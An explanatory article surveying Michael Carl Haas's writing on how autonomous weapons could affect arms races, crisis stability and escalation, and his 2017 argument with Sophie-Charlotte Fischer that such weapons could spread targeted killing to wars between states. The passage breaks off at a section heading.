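# Michael Carl Haas on autonomous weapons and the future of targeted killing

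## Who Michael Carl Haas is, and the terms of the debate he joined

Michael Carl Haas is a security scholar who worked at the Center for Security Studies of ETH Zurich and wrote about how autonomous weapons would affect relations between states. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), an essay for the American foreign-policy magazine The National Interest, he asked whether such weapons would make arms races, first strikes and runaway escalation more likely. In *The Evolution of Targeted Killing Practices* (2017), Haas and Fischer argued that autonomous aircraft could extend the killing of selected individuals from counter-terrorism to wars between states.

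Little about his career is public. The author note to the 2017 article describes him as a researcher in the Global Security team at CSS and a doctoral student at the Institute for Security Policy of Kiel University in Germany. He listed his interests as air and missile power, the spread of advanced conventional weapons and the handling of military crises between states, and he had written policy pieces for the *RUSI Journal*, *The Diplomat* and *The National Interest*. His mix of research and policy writing suited CSS, which combines research with policy consultancy, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zürich*. By October 2019 he was a senior researcher there, according to the International Centre for Defence and Security's *Michael Carl Haas* (2019), a speaker page for a Baltic defence conference where he joined a session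 on the state of technology. Public sources do not seem to show a later post or a completed thesis. The American political scientist Michael Haas, born in 1938, is a different person.

His co-author, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, was a PhD candidate at CSS in 2017, studying arms control and the strategic effects of new military and dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses).

### Autonomous weapons and their neighbours

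Both works depend on a distinction between weapons whose targets are picked by a person and weapons that pick their own, which everyday talk of "killer drones" blurs. The best-known definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which defines it as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ..." The directive is a policy that binds only the US military, but states had no agreed definition, and *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that participants in the international debate widely used the American one.

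To engage a target is to attack it, but the key word in the definition is "select". A weapon is still autonomous if a person chooses the area, loads the instructions and switches it on, as long as the weapon later chooses the particular radar or truck without anyone's involvement. The definition expressly includes "human-supervised" systems, which an operator can override but which do not wait for the operator before they fire. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has already selected.

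The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023), an organisation critical of autonomous weapons, found the definition almost unchanged. The new text drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as "a person who operates ...", so the meaning is the same. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 directing the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No new text seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026, which leaves the 2023 wording in force.

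Both versions allow autonomous weapons but require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and both review some weapons more strictly than others. Under the 2012 version, semi-autonomous weapons went through ordinary procurement, as did some non-lethal systems, such as jammers aimed at equipment. So did supervised autonomous systems that defended a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack, provided that they did not select people as targets. Everything else needed approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary could waive most of that review in cases of urgent military need. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps both stages of review and limits the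 defensive exemption to systems that target objects ("materiel targets"). Under either text, an autonomous aircraft built to hunt a particular person would have needed approval from officials near the top of the Pentagon, who could grant it.

Israel's Harpy is the usual example of an autonomous weapon already in service. It is a small uncrewed aircraft that can circle over an area for several hours, search for enemy radars and destroy one when it finds it. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, counted it among the few systems with this ability. Its operators decide where it goes and what type of target it attacks, and the Harpy finds the particular radar. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, pointed out that it will destroy the radar whether it stands on a military base or on top of a school.

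Haas's list was broader. It began with the Soviet P-700 Granit, an anti-ship missile that flies in swarms and acquires its targets from instructions loaded before launch. It also included Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile and Norway's Joint Strike Missile, which, he wrote, others had described as acting autonomously. A broad list soon includes weapons that nobody considers new. Horowitz observed that if a homing munition "selects" its target, then autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. Most writers leave out the American AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that a pilot fires at something visible only on radar and that then steers itself, because the pilot picks the target before launch. People in the US defence establishment also still disagree about the boundary. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) traces much of the current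 confusion there to the lack of any shared understanding of the term.

Horowitz tried to get round the problem by dividing autonomous weapons into three levels. The lowest is the munition, such as the Harpy. Next is the platform, a ship or aircraft that chooses targets and fires munitions at them. The highest is a planning system that takes over the work of commanders and their staffs. The prototypes that caught Haas's attention in 2014, including the American X-47B and the European nEUROn, were uncrewed combat aircraft, so they count as platforms. When Horowitz wrote, almost no autonomous platforms were in service apart from defensive guns on ships and bases. He imagined a drone very similar to the kind the 2017 article discusses, which after activation would fly off, find a particular person and fire missiles at him. Horowitz added that no military appeared to be planning one.

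Autonomous weapons have killed people since then. In about 2024, ten drones crashed into a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. Their maker said AI had identified the targets. Horowitz's scheme would class the drones as munitions, closer to the Harpy than to the hunting aircraft.

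A remotely piloted aircraft differs from all of these because a person flies it and fires its weapons from a distance. The American MQ-9 Reaper is the standard example. Its autopilot may do much of the flying, but the Reaper still falls outside the directive's definition because autonomy there means choosing targets, not steering. The Reaper depends on its link to the crew on the ground. If an enemy jams that link, the aircraft's owner has a strong reason to let it carry on alone. The 2012 directive addressed this directly by forbidding semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft from starting to choose their own targets when communications fail.

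Decision-support systems are software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. One example is the Israeli military's Gospel, which recommended buildings and other sites in Gaza as targets in the war that began in October 2023. Horowitz's planning systems would no longer fit this definition if commanders handed over the decision itself. His test was whether an algorithm remains "one input into human judgment". This can be hard to apply, because an officer who approves each suggestion after a few seconds' thought has still made the decision, and the definition doesn't account for how little thought went into it.

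### Targeted killing and assassination

Targeted killing is a state's deliberate killing of a chosen individual who is not in its custody. This definition excludes the execution of prisoners, and also ordinary combat, in which soldiers fire at whoever is on the other side rather than at a chosen person. It covers killings with any weapon, including a sniper's rifle or a Reaper drone.

Scholars have defined targeted killing both more broadly and more narrowly. *The Lure of Novelty*, a study of how diplomats, officials and academics use the phrase, based in part on more than 900 UN Security Council debates, quotes one definition that covers any use of lethal force against a person with the intention of killing him. The study notes that this would include murder. Another definition covers only alleged terrorists whom a government has approved for killing and cannot reasonably arrest. This fits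 American and Israeli practice in the 2000s fairly well, but it would have excluded Haas and Fischer's question of whether states would use the same methods against each other, since an enemy general is not an alleged terrorist.

"Targeted killing" and "assassination" differ mainly in usage. Both can describe the same act, and *The Lure of Novelty* finds that some speakers at the UN use them almost interchangeably to condemn a killing, as when insurgents in Mogadishu killed government officials. Other speakers, notably American officials, have used "targeted killing" to stress that a strike was precise and lawful. Still others use it for a supposedly new kind of force that fits neither war nor policing. "Assassination" has a narrower use and suggests a political murder. An executive order has forbidden US government employees to take part in assassination since 1976, so American officials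 have good reason to prefer the newer phrase. *The Lure of Novelty* argues that this phrase helped make respectable some claims that lawyers had long rejected, and that the practice is much older than the phrase, since the American and Israeli governments defended "assassination in self-defence" in the 1980s and 1990s. The argument about vocabulary is persuasive, but it does not settle whether any given strike was lawful, which depends on where it happened, who the target was and whether an armed conflict was under way.

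Scholars who wrote about targeted killing between 2014 and 2017 mostly had in mind the American drone campaign that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States used missiles fired from remotely piloted aircraft to kill suspected members of al-Qaeda and allied groups. The strikes began in Afghanistan and spread to Yemen in 2002, Pakistan in 2004 and later Somalia. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran part of the campaign and the military ran the rest. Strikes in Pakistan peaked in 2010, under President Obama. The legal dispute centred on the fact that much of the campaign took place far from any recognised battlefield. Officials claimed a right of self-defence on the territory of states that were "unable or unwilling" to deal with the threat. Obama said in 2013 that there must be "near-certainty" that a strike would kill or injure no civilians.

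Haas and Fischer were more interested in the military thinking behind the campaign. They saw it as an application of leadership targeting, the theory that an attacker can paralyse or defeat an organisation by striking its leaders. They remarked that under Obama the civilian staff of the National Security Council and the CIA had gained outsized influence over how the theory was applied. Early signs under President Trump suggested a less centralised procedure.

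The campaign also affected how people thought about military robots in general. Horowitz complained that people tended to treat the whole field as if it were all drone strikes, when armed forces also wanted robots for truck convoys and for finding mines. He wrote in a note that banning drones because states use them for targeted killing would be like banning the aeroplane in the early twentieth century for the same reason, since the killing is separate from the means of killing. The 2017 article in effect accepts this distinction and examines what happens when armed forces that already have a theory of why such killings work acquire a new means of carrying them out.

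### A debate about law and morality

In August 2014 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, published the paper *Autonomous Military Technology*. In it, Carafano (2014) observed that armed drones still dominated discussion of future war, but that a second dispute, over autonomous weapons, was growing. Human Rights Watch had already published a case against "killer robots" in 2012. By April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, was calling for a pre-emptive ban. That same month Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, submitted a critical report on such weapons to the Human Rights Council.

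Governments took up autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms which cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Their first meeting, in May 2014, was an informal gathering of experts with no mandate to negotiate. Two more had followed by the time Sauer (2016) published *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, and formal talks began only in 2017. Part of the early work was to define the subject. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, a briefing from the same month as Haas's essay, Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) explained that many states already used simple autonomous weapons under human supervision, mainly to shoot down incoming rockets and missiles.

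The case for a ban rested largely on the laws of war, which require soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain. Klare gives the example of fighters who mount weapons on ordinary pickup trucks and hide them under tarpaulins, and suggests that a hardened veteran might tell these trucks from civilian ones but a machine probably would not. Defenders of the weapons replied that human soldiers also kill unlawfully, out of rage or exhaustion, and cited the roboticist Ronald Arkin's reasons for expecting machines to do so less often. Neither side had much evidence in 2014, because most of the weapons did not exist.

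Critics also feared that nobody would be held responsible for a machine's crimes. The programmer might not have foreseen the situation, and the commander might have been unable to predict what the weapon would do. Horowitz thought that rules could solve most of this problem, for instance by making commanders responsible for their robots as they already are for their troops. He conceded that this would be unfair to a commander whose machine malfunctioned. He also pointed out that nobody was held personally accountable when an American Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, so existing weapons did not guarantee accountability either.

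Another objection would remain however much the technology improved, so test results are unlikely to settle it. Heyns held that decisions over life and death in war may require compassion and intuition, and the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that justice cannot be delegated to an automated process. On this view, being killed by a machine wrongs the victim even if the attack is lawful and accurate. Horowitz accepted that the argument had moral force but suspected that it romanticised war, since artillery and bombers had killed impersonally for a century.

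These objections concern the person targeted or the person responsible for the attack. An autonomous aircraft that never hit a civilian, under a commander who accepted full responsibility for it, would meet the first two, but it might still frighten a rival government into attacking first. Haas set out to fill this gap. He wrote in 2014 that moral and legal standpoints "currently dominate the debate", while the strategic consequences of the weapons remained "underexplored" and came up only in vague allusions. He was rude about the activists, whom he thought more given to "righteous indignation" than to detached analysis. This was harsh, since the movement's legal arguments were often careful, but his description of the literature was fair. An open letter from more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers did warn of a "military AI arms race" in 2015, but Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems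 and International Crises*, still found the strategic side of the subject relatively unexamined.

Haas did not dismiss the moral and legal questions, and he thought it important to look at the weapons from several angles. His own angle had a practical advantage, because even a defence ministry unmoved by humanitarian appeals has to care whether a new weapon makes its country less secure. If autonomous weapons did so, he argued, decision-makers would have an added incentive to weigh the military benefits against the harm to national security. He also allowed that the weapons might not harm stability, which would strengthen the military case for buying them.

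## Haas's policy writing from 2014: autonomous weapons and the risk of war between states

Haas's essay, subtitled "The Military's Smartest Toys?", appeared in The National Interest on 20 November 2014. He took its central terms from Cold War strategic thinking. Arms-race stability means that rivals feel little pressure to answer each other's new weapons with more of their own, and crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Haas also asked how far a war would spread once it had begun. One of his main worries was inadvertent escalation, in which conventional attacks unintentionally threaten an opponent's nuclear forces.

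A weapon can do badly on one of these tests and well on another. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, give the example of nuclear submarines. The superpowers built them partly out of fear of a first strike, and they then fed the arms race. But once at sea, the submarines made a first strike less attractive, because nobody could expect to sink them all.

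### Arms races

Haas began by noting that iron swords, breech-loading rifles and multiple-warhead missiles all gave their first owners a substantial edge, and that rivals usually had to adopt them too. His main comparison was with HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, which made ships launched only a few years earlier almost obsolete. He argued that if autonomous weapons proved much better than human-controlled ones in some important kind of fighting, advanced armed forces would find it hard to do without them for long, whatever their misgivings. Some governments would want an advantage, others would fear that a rival might get the weapons first, and the rest might wait until the weapons had won a battle.

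Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, described this pressure in 2016. He promised that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, except for things that move faster than humans can react. But in remarks quoted by Altmann and Sauer, he admitted that a competitor might be "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

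Haas thought air combat was a likely place for such an advantage to appear. A machine can decide faster and more consistently than a pilot and make turns that a human body could not withstand. He quoted Michael Byrnes, a US Air Force officer, who claimed that one machine-piloted aircraft with enough fuel and "a few hundred rounds of ammunition" could destroy an entire fleet of crewed ones. Haas did not endorse the claim, but he argued that even if it were only partly right, the world's best air forces could become outdated.

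Haas thought most advanced forces would modernise, but he did not predict an endless worldwide race. The competition might be only moderate once they all had a basic autonomous capability. In his view, the dangerous period would come earlier, when one side of a rivalry had the weapons and the other did not. Restoring a balance might then take several rounds of catching up. He thought rivals with large economies, particularly the United States and China, could keep competing this way the longest.

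Haas then qualified the argument heavily. He wrote that the most likely course was a gradual slide in which crewed, uncrewed, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems would exist side by side for decades and nothing would suddenly become obsolete. He found the effects of this slower change hard to judge and said only that "the potential for instability would likely remain". This is the weakest step in the essay, because he had expected instability to come from a sudden gap between rivals, and without that gap the Dreadnought comparison adds little support.

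Combat aircraft have so far gained autonomy gradually. The X-47B, the American prototype that Haas had in mind, autonomously took off from a carrier, landed on one and refuelled in the air. The US Navy never turned it into a strike aircraft, and in 2016 it redirected the programme towards an uncrewed tanker, the MQ-25. In 2023 the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had AI fly a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed one, with safety pilots on board. Two prototype uncrewed fighters, one from General Atomics and one from Anduril, first flew in August and October 2025. The Air Force wants them to accompany crewed fighters, with a person authorising the use of weapons. Haas had also expected the Air Force's next long-range bomber to be "optionally manned". Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that the United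 States decided against an uncrewed nuclear role for this aircraft, now called the B-21. No air force seems to have fielded anything like the fighter that Byrnes described.

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, disputed that the competition is an arms race. He used a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, under which rivals are in an arms race only if their rivalry makes military spending grow abnormally fast. Wallace treated real growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year as normal and growth above 10 per cent as suggesting a race. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, or about 0.7 per cent of its budget, which was far too little to qualify. The estimate is now six years old and does not show current spending. Scharre's argument does little to weaken Haas's, because Haas was concerned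 with the balance between particular rivals, which can shift without a surge in total spending.

Scharre preferred to call the situation a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. He also warned, as Haas had not, that a government may skimp on testing if it believes it is in a race. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, shows that this can happen even without AI. Under pressure to keep to schedule, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a known aerodynamic problem, and in April 2000 the problem caused a crash that killed 19 people.

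Scholars also disagree about how many states would compete. Altmann and Sauer expected the weapons to spread easily, because autonomy depends mostly on software, which people can copy or steal, and many of the sensors are already on the civilian market. Leys accepted that anyone might soon be able to make a cheap drone dive at whatever moves. But he thought weapons able to trouble a great power would be complex, and that for some time only the most advanced militaries could build them. Leys's view is closer to the lopsided contest between a few rich rivals that Haas described.

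### Crises

Haas saw no more reason to attack an autonomous aircraft sitting on its base than to attack a similar aircraft with a pilot. But if an autonomous system becomes much harder to find and defeat once activated, the enemy has a reason to destroy it before then. The owner knows this and has a reason to activate it early. The enemy may then activate its own systems in response, bringing both sides closer to war even if neither wanted one.

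This argument holds only if the weapons are much easier to hit when inactive than when active. Crewed bombers, too, are easy to hit on the runway and much harder to hit in the air, and air forces have managed this problem for decades by dispersing them or keeping some on alert. Haas mentioned another possible weak point, a handful of exposed centres that load the weapons' instructions before each mission, but added that designers could avoid it.

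His more original point was about psychology. An autonomous weapon on patrol during a crisis would be outside its owner's immediate control, and the AI directing it would become "an additional actor participating in the crisis", although a tightly constrained one. The other side would then have to worry about what the machine might do as well as what its owner intended. Haas admitted that the same was true of Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers during the Cold War and sometimes acted without effective political supervision.

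Altmann and Sauer, who do not cite Haas, extended this to the case where both sides have such weapons. They imagined two swarms of autonomous aircraft close together during a severe crisis. One side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket and has a fraction of a second to evade or shoot back. The other side's software responds, and the shooting starts before anyone has considered whether the first signal was real. Several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War led to no retaliation because people had time to check them, typically 10 to 30 minutes for ballistic missiles. Altmann and Sauer feared that faster weapons would take this time away.

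Altmann and Sauer's evidence that interacting algorithms can spiral out of control comes from commerce. In 2011 the pricing software of two booksellers on Amazon pushed an out-of-print biology textbook up to $23.7 million, and high-frequency trading played a part in the sudden fall of the New York stock market in May 2010. The exchange had automatic circuit breakers that suspended trading, but no authority above two hostile states could suspend a battle. These cases show that such spirals happen, but not how often weapons would produce them, and armed forces have stronger reasons than booksellers to test for them. Altmann and Sauer also accepted that the spiral would not occur against an enemy without autonomous weapons.

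Haas ended this part of the essay with two opposing points. Shooting down an uncrewed aircraft kills no one, so a government may be more willing to do it and may wrongly expect to get away with it. But autonomous weapons might also make both sides more careful, through what the economist Thomas Schelling called "a threat that leaves something to chance". Schelling meant that a state can frighten an opponent by letting a situation slip partly out of anyone's control, and autonomous weapons might frighten both sides in this way. Haas did not say which effect he thought was stronger.

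Leys offered a partial answer. In one of his scenarios, an American F-35 fighter and four autonomous escorts patrol disputed airspace in the South China Sea. A Chinese drone comes dangerously close, and one of the escorts rams it. Each side blames the other and sends more uncrewed patrols, but no pilot has died and neither public demands revenge. Leys concluded that the weapons might make such crises "more likely but less dangerous". As evidence, he compared the American outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the muted response when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. Two incidents involving different countries are weak evidence, but they suggest that the absence of a crew matters, as Haas supposed.

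Leys also saw a diplomatic use for the uncertainty that worried Haas. If a Russian air-defence battery shot down a Turkish jet and Moscow blamed a software fault, the United States could treat the attack as an accident and avoid joining a war. In his words, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." He conceded that leaders might still hold the weapon's owner responsible.

### Escalation and the loss of recall

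Haas argued that once fighting starts, much depends on whether leaders can still stop or redirect their forces. Recallability is the ability to call a weapon back or change its orders after launch. An autonomous aircraft is more recallable than a ballistic missile, and no less recallable than a crewed aircraft as long as both stay out of heavily defended airspace. Inside that airspace it is less recallable than a crewed aircraft, because the enemy will jam its communications and the radio signals needed to keep a person constantly in charge could give away its position. Close supervision is therefore hardest on the missions where autonomy is most useful. Haas estimated that such aircraft could be out of contact, at least intermittently, for twelve hours or more.

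Suppose an autonomous aircraft enters defended airspace at midnight to destroy mobile missile launchers, and will have no contact with its base for twelve hours. At four in the morning the two governments agree to a ceasefire, but the aircraft's owner cannot contact it until noon. At seven it finds a launcher and destroys it, as instructed. The enemy government must decide whether the strike was left over from the war or a deliberate breach of the ceasefire, and its main evidence is the attacking side's own account.

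Designers could reduce the risk by making the aircraft stop attacking after three hours unless it received fresh permission, but this would waste most of a twelve-hour mission. They could also have the aircraft listen for a broadcast order to stop, which it could do without transmitting anything. Jamming might block the order, although an enemy that wanted the ceasefire to hold would have good reason to switch off its jammers.

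Leys imagined a similar case at sea. The United States and China destroy each other's military satellites, and two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire. An American autonomous submersible that has not received word of the ceasefire sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Straits of Malacca. American officials must admit they cannot call off the submersibles until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks. Leys explained the damage with another of Schelling's ideas, that a threat works only if the other side believes the attacks will stop when it complies. A state cannot promise this if it cannot recall its weapons.

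Haas conceded that crewed submarines already present similar risks. He cited HMS Conqueror, which sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano during the Falklands War of 1982. The example is awkward because British ministers had authorised the attack, so it illustrates the political consequences of a sinking better than lost contact. He also noted that submarines do not operate over the enemy's home territory, which he considered a potentially significant difference.

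Even an aircraft that nobody wants to recall may attack the wrong target. It has to compare what its sensors detect with information loaded before the flight, and an enemy who knows this will try to fool it. Haas listed methods such as deploying dummy weapons, moving real ones next to dams or nuclear power stations, and disguising them as something an attacker is not allowed to hit. An enemy might even make protected sites look like military ones.

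His most worrying example was the DF-21, a Chinese medium-range ballistic missile. It comes in a nuclear version, a conventional version for land targets and another for ships, and the same organisation deploys them all. An aircraft sent to destroy the anti-ship missiles could destroy nuclear ones by mistake, and Beijing might conclude that the attacker was trying to disarm it. Haas thought only reliable, current intelligence about which units had which missiles could prevent this, and that even such intelligence might not be enough. A human pilot would need the same intelligence, but with autonomous aircraft there may be nobody in a position to halt the strikes when their pattern begins to look alarming.

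This can happen even if the attacker makes no mistake. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), the defence researcher Burgess Laird imagined a war in the Baltic region around 2030. To drive back an invasion, NATO uses autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Russia's nuclear forces rely on the same kinds of networks, so Moscow could mistake a conventional campaign for the start of an attack on its deterrent and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while it still could. Zapfe and Haas also wrote about the region in *Access for Allies?* (2016), but they considered how NATO could reassure its Baltic members without provoking Russia.

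Horowitz gives reasons to doubt that such attacks would succeed. To destroy a country's mobile launchers, an attacker would have to track them all at once, pass on their positions and strike before they moved, while the defender was trying to hide them. These difficulties make a deliberate disarming strike look unattractive, but they are less reassuring about inadvertent escalation, which depends on what the defender fears. Altmann and Sauer argued that the possibility of a disarming strike by swarms would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous, even if the attacker had no confidence that it would work.

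### Where Haas placed the burden of proof

Haas expected governments to decide about autonomous weapons on practical grounds, by asking whether the advantages of removing human supervision at the point of attack justified the risks. He did not call for a ban, and he warned policymakers against being pushed by the weapons' advocates or by "activists in search of the next class of weapons to ban". But he wanted proponents to bear the burden of proof, "especially where nuclear weapons come into play", and he wanted states to seriously explore mutual restraint. He thought states should at least study the strategic risks much more thoroughly before turning their prototypes into operational weapons.

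Haas also conceded that none of these dangers was "new or unique" to autonomous weapons, and that they would probably remain even if the weapons were never built. This weakens several of his arguments for making these weapons in particular prove themselves. The lower threshold for shooting applies just as much to remotely piloted aircraft, which also have nobody on board, and any conventional attack on DF-21 launchers risks hitting nuclear ones. His case for special caution is strongest for a machine that chooses its own targets deep inside enemy territory and that nobody can contact for half a day. Such a machine could make existing dangers worse because it combines risks that other weapons mostly present separately.

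Evidence is still scarce, so whichever side bears the burden of proof loses until more arrives. Horowitz finds plausible arguments both that AI will make nuclear war more likely and that it won't, but no empirical evidence that could settle the matter. His own theory gives some support to Haas's demand for study before deployment. People often trust new technologies too much at first, and Horowitz thinks AI would pose the greatest risk to stability during that period. He is more hopeful than Haas about the armed forces, which want weapons that work and dislike giving up control of them. Haas allowed that advocates might be right that autonomous weapons could strengthen deterrence, but he did not explain what evidence should count as proof.

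Haas also did not explain what mutual restraint would involve. Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement among the leading military powers to keep autonomous swarms apart and to put nuclear weapons off limits to them. They rejected it because those powers would have to give up more military capability than any of them would accept, and because it would not address the legal and moral objections. They called instead for a binding ban on deploying and using the weapons. A ban would require the same powers to give up even more, so their first objection also applies to their own proposal. Checking compliance would also be hard, since an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can look identical from outside. Altmann and Sauer suggested that each weapon keep a secure electronic record of its attacks, which inspectors could ask to see after a suspicious incident.

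Horowitz proposes something more modest, modelled on the US-Soviet agreement to prevent naval incidents. States would share some information about the autonomous systems they deploy and tell each other about accidents. He also favours a commitment, which Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024, to keep people in charge of any decision to launch nuclear weapons. Neither measure would bring back an aircraft that had lost contact, but a government that had already warned its rival about such aircraft might find it easier to explain an attack after a ceasefire. Horowitz expects the most reluctance from states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, which he also thinks are the most likely to take risks with automation.

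## The 2017 article with Sophie-Charlotte Fischer: how targeted killing could spread to wars between states

In a 2014 essay, Haas had asked whether autonomous weapons would make war more likely. He and Fischer then considered whom states might kill with these weapons in an article published in August 2017 in *Contemporary Security Policy*, as part of a special issue on targeted killing and international order. Senn and Troy (2017) introduced the issue with *The transformation of targeted killing and international order*. They observed that most scholars had asked whether such killings complied with existing rules, and few had asked whether the killings were changing the rules.

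Haas and Fischer argued that autonomous aircraft would give advanced Western armed forces a new means of attacking an enemy's leaders, which their theories of war already favour. This combination could extend targeted killing beyond counter-terrorism and further weaken long-standing norms on the use of force, including between states. They thought international regulation was unlikely to prevent this. Centralised control, with political and military leaders deciding on individual strikes themselves, might reduce the effect but would not remove it. Senn and Troy also report that the article repeated a concern from the 2014 essay, that wider use of targeted killing would make crises more likely to escalate.

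Haas and Fischer hedged almost every step of their forecast with "may" or "unlikely". This makes the forecast hard to refute as a whole, but each step can be tested separately.

### The theory of striking leaders

The best-known version of the theory comes from John Warden, a US Air Force colonel. His 1995 article "The Enemy as a System" describes an enemy as five concentric rings. Leadership is at the centre, followed by essentials such as electricity and oil, infrastructure such as roads, the population, and finally the armed forces. An army usually has to fight through the outermost ring first, but Warden wanted aircraft to fly over it and strike the centre, because only the leaders can decide to give up. If the attacker could not strike the leaders themselves, it could cut their communications or damage the other rings until they decided that fighting on was not worth the losses. Warden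 also wanted to hit many targets at once, so that the enemy had no time to repair or adapt.

Warden's staff drew up the first plan for bombing Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. David Deptula, who helped to plan the campaign that followed, became the leading advocate of "effects-based operations". Planners who use this method decide what effect they want on the enemy's behaviour and then look for the smallest attack that would produce it. In 1991, for example, they sent fewer bombs against each Iraqi air-defence centre than were needed to demolish it, because they only needed to stop the staff from working.

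The same reasoning can make people targets, because if an organisation is a network, removing the people at its most important points might disable the rest. Senn and Troy think this idea helps explain why targeted killing came to look like an attractive answer to terrorism. It also explains why Haas and Fischer thought the Obama administration's drone campaign fitted the theory so well. Großklaus (2018), in *The Intertextuality of Global Norms*, traces the language of "decapitation" from nuclear planning through Warden's rings to the war on terror. Haas and Fischer thought new weapons might bring the theory, which was first meant for fighting states and later used against terrorists, back to wars between states.

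The armed forces never fully agreed on the theory. In 2008 General James Mattis, then head of US Joint Forces Command, told his staff to stop using the terms and concepts of effects-based operations, partly because the concepts depended on planners being able to predict an enemy's reactions. Haas and Fischer listed his memorandum among their references. *From Douhet to drones, air warfare, and the evolution of targeting* (2016) names several other influences on what air forces attack, including their organisation and the competition between services for money. Still, the US military continued to hunt individual leaders after Mattis's order. Interest in the theory has lasted too. A chapter on American air power and AI in *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) reproduces Warden's rings, and Deptula himself wrote about autonomous weapons in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the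 Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2024).

### What autonomy would add

States could already attack leaders from the air in 2017, but each method had a drawback. A cruise missile is aimed at a place, and the target may leave before it arrives. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan where it hoped to find Osama bin Laden, but he was not there. A Reaper drone can circle over a house for hours and wait for someone to come out, but it is slow, needs a radio link and would not survive long against modern air defences. A crewed stealth aircraft can get past those defences, but the pilot tires and may be captured.

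An autonomous stealth aircraft could in principle combine the advantages by waiting inside defended airspace without a constant link to its base and striking when the target appeared. The subtitle of a 2014 study by Scharre, which Haas and Fischer consulted, lists the attractions of military robots as "range, persistence and daring". "Daring" means that commanders can take greater risks with a machine than with a crew. These qualities matter far more against a state than against a militant group without air defences, which gives Haas and Fischer a good reason to expect the technology to affect wars between states in particular.

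Autonomy helps less with finding the right person. A Harpy can find a radar by its distinctive signal, but a minister in one of six identical cars gives off no such signal. American drone crews relied on informers, intercepted calls, long surveillance and teams of analysts. The United States acknowledged 50 air strikes aimed at Iraqi leaders during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Human Rights Watch found in *Off Target* (2003) that none had killed its intended target. The attackers often relied on the position of a satellite phone, which they could locate only to within about 100 metres. An autonomous aircraft with the same information would probably have bombed the same buildings. Better sensors and recognition software might solve the problem, but they would also help a piloted aircraft.

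Targeted killing between states doesn't require autonomy. American fighters shot down the aircraft carrying the Japanese admiral Isoroku Yamamoto in 1943, after codebreakers read his itinerary. Russian forces killed Dzhokhar Dudayev, the leader of separatist Chechnya, in 1996, reportedly with missiles guided by the signal from his satellite phone. Haas and Fischer consulted press reports from 2013 and 2016 about a South Korean missile that could hit North Korea's leaders and a plan to kill Kim Jong-un. More recently, *Self-defence against individuals* discusses Ukraine's attacks on senior Russian officers, which relied on American intelligence.

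ETH Zurich's record of the 2017 article lists both "hybrid war" and "interstate war" among its subjects. Hybrid war mixes open force with covert or deniable means, as when Russia sent soldiers without insignia into Crimea in 2014. An uncrewed aircraft might be useful in such a conflict, since its owner could deny sending it and the enemy could not capture a pilot. Simple weapons can also be used deniably. In October 2016 a bomb in a lift killed Arsen Pavlov, a commander of the Russian-backed separatists in Donetsk, and the separatists and Ukraine blamed different culprits.

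These cases do not refute Haas and Fischer's claim that autonomy could help targeted killing spread, since it could also spread in other ways. But if states kill more of each other's leaders with ordinary missiles, that would be evidence that Haas and Fischer were right about targeted killing spreading, not necessarily about the part autonomous weapons would play.

### Whether killing leaders works

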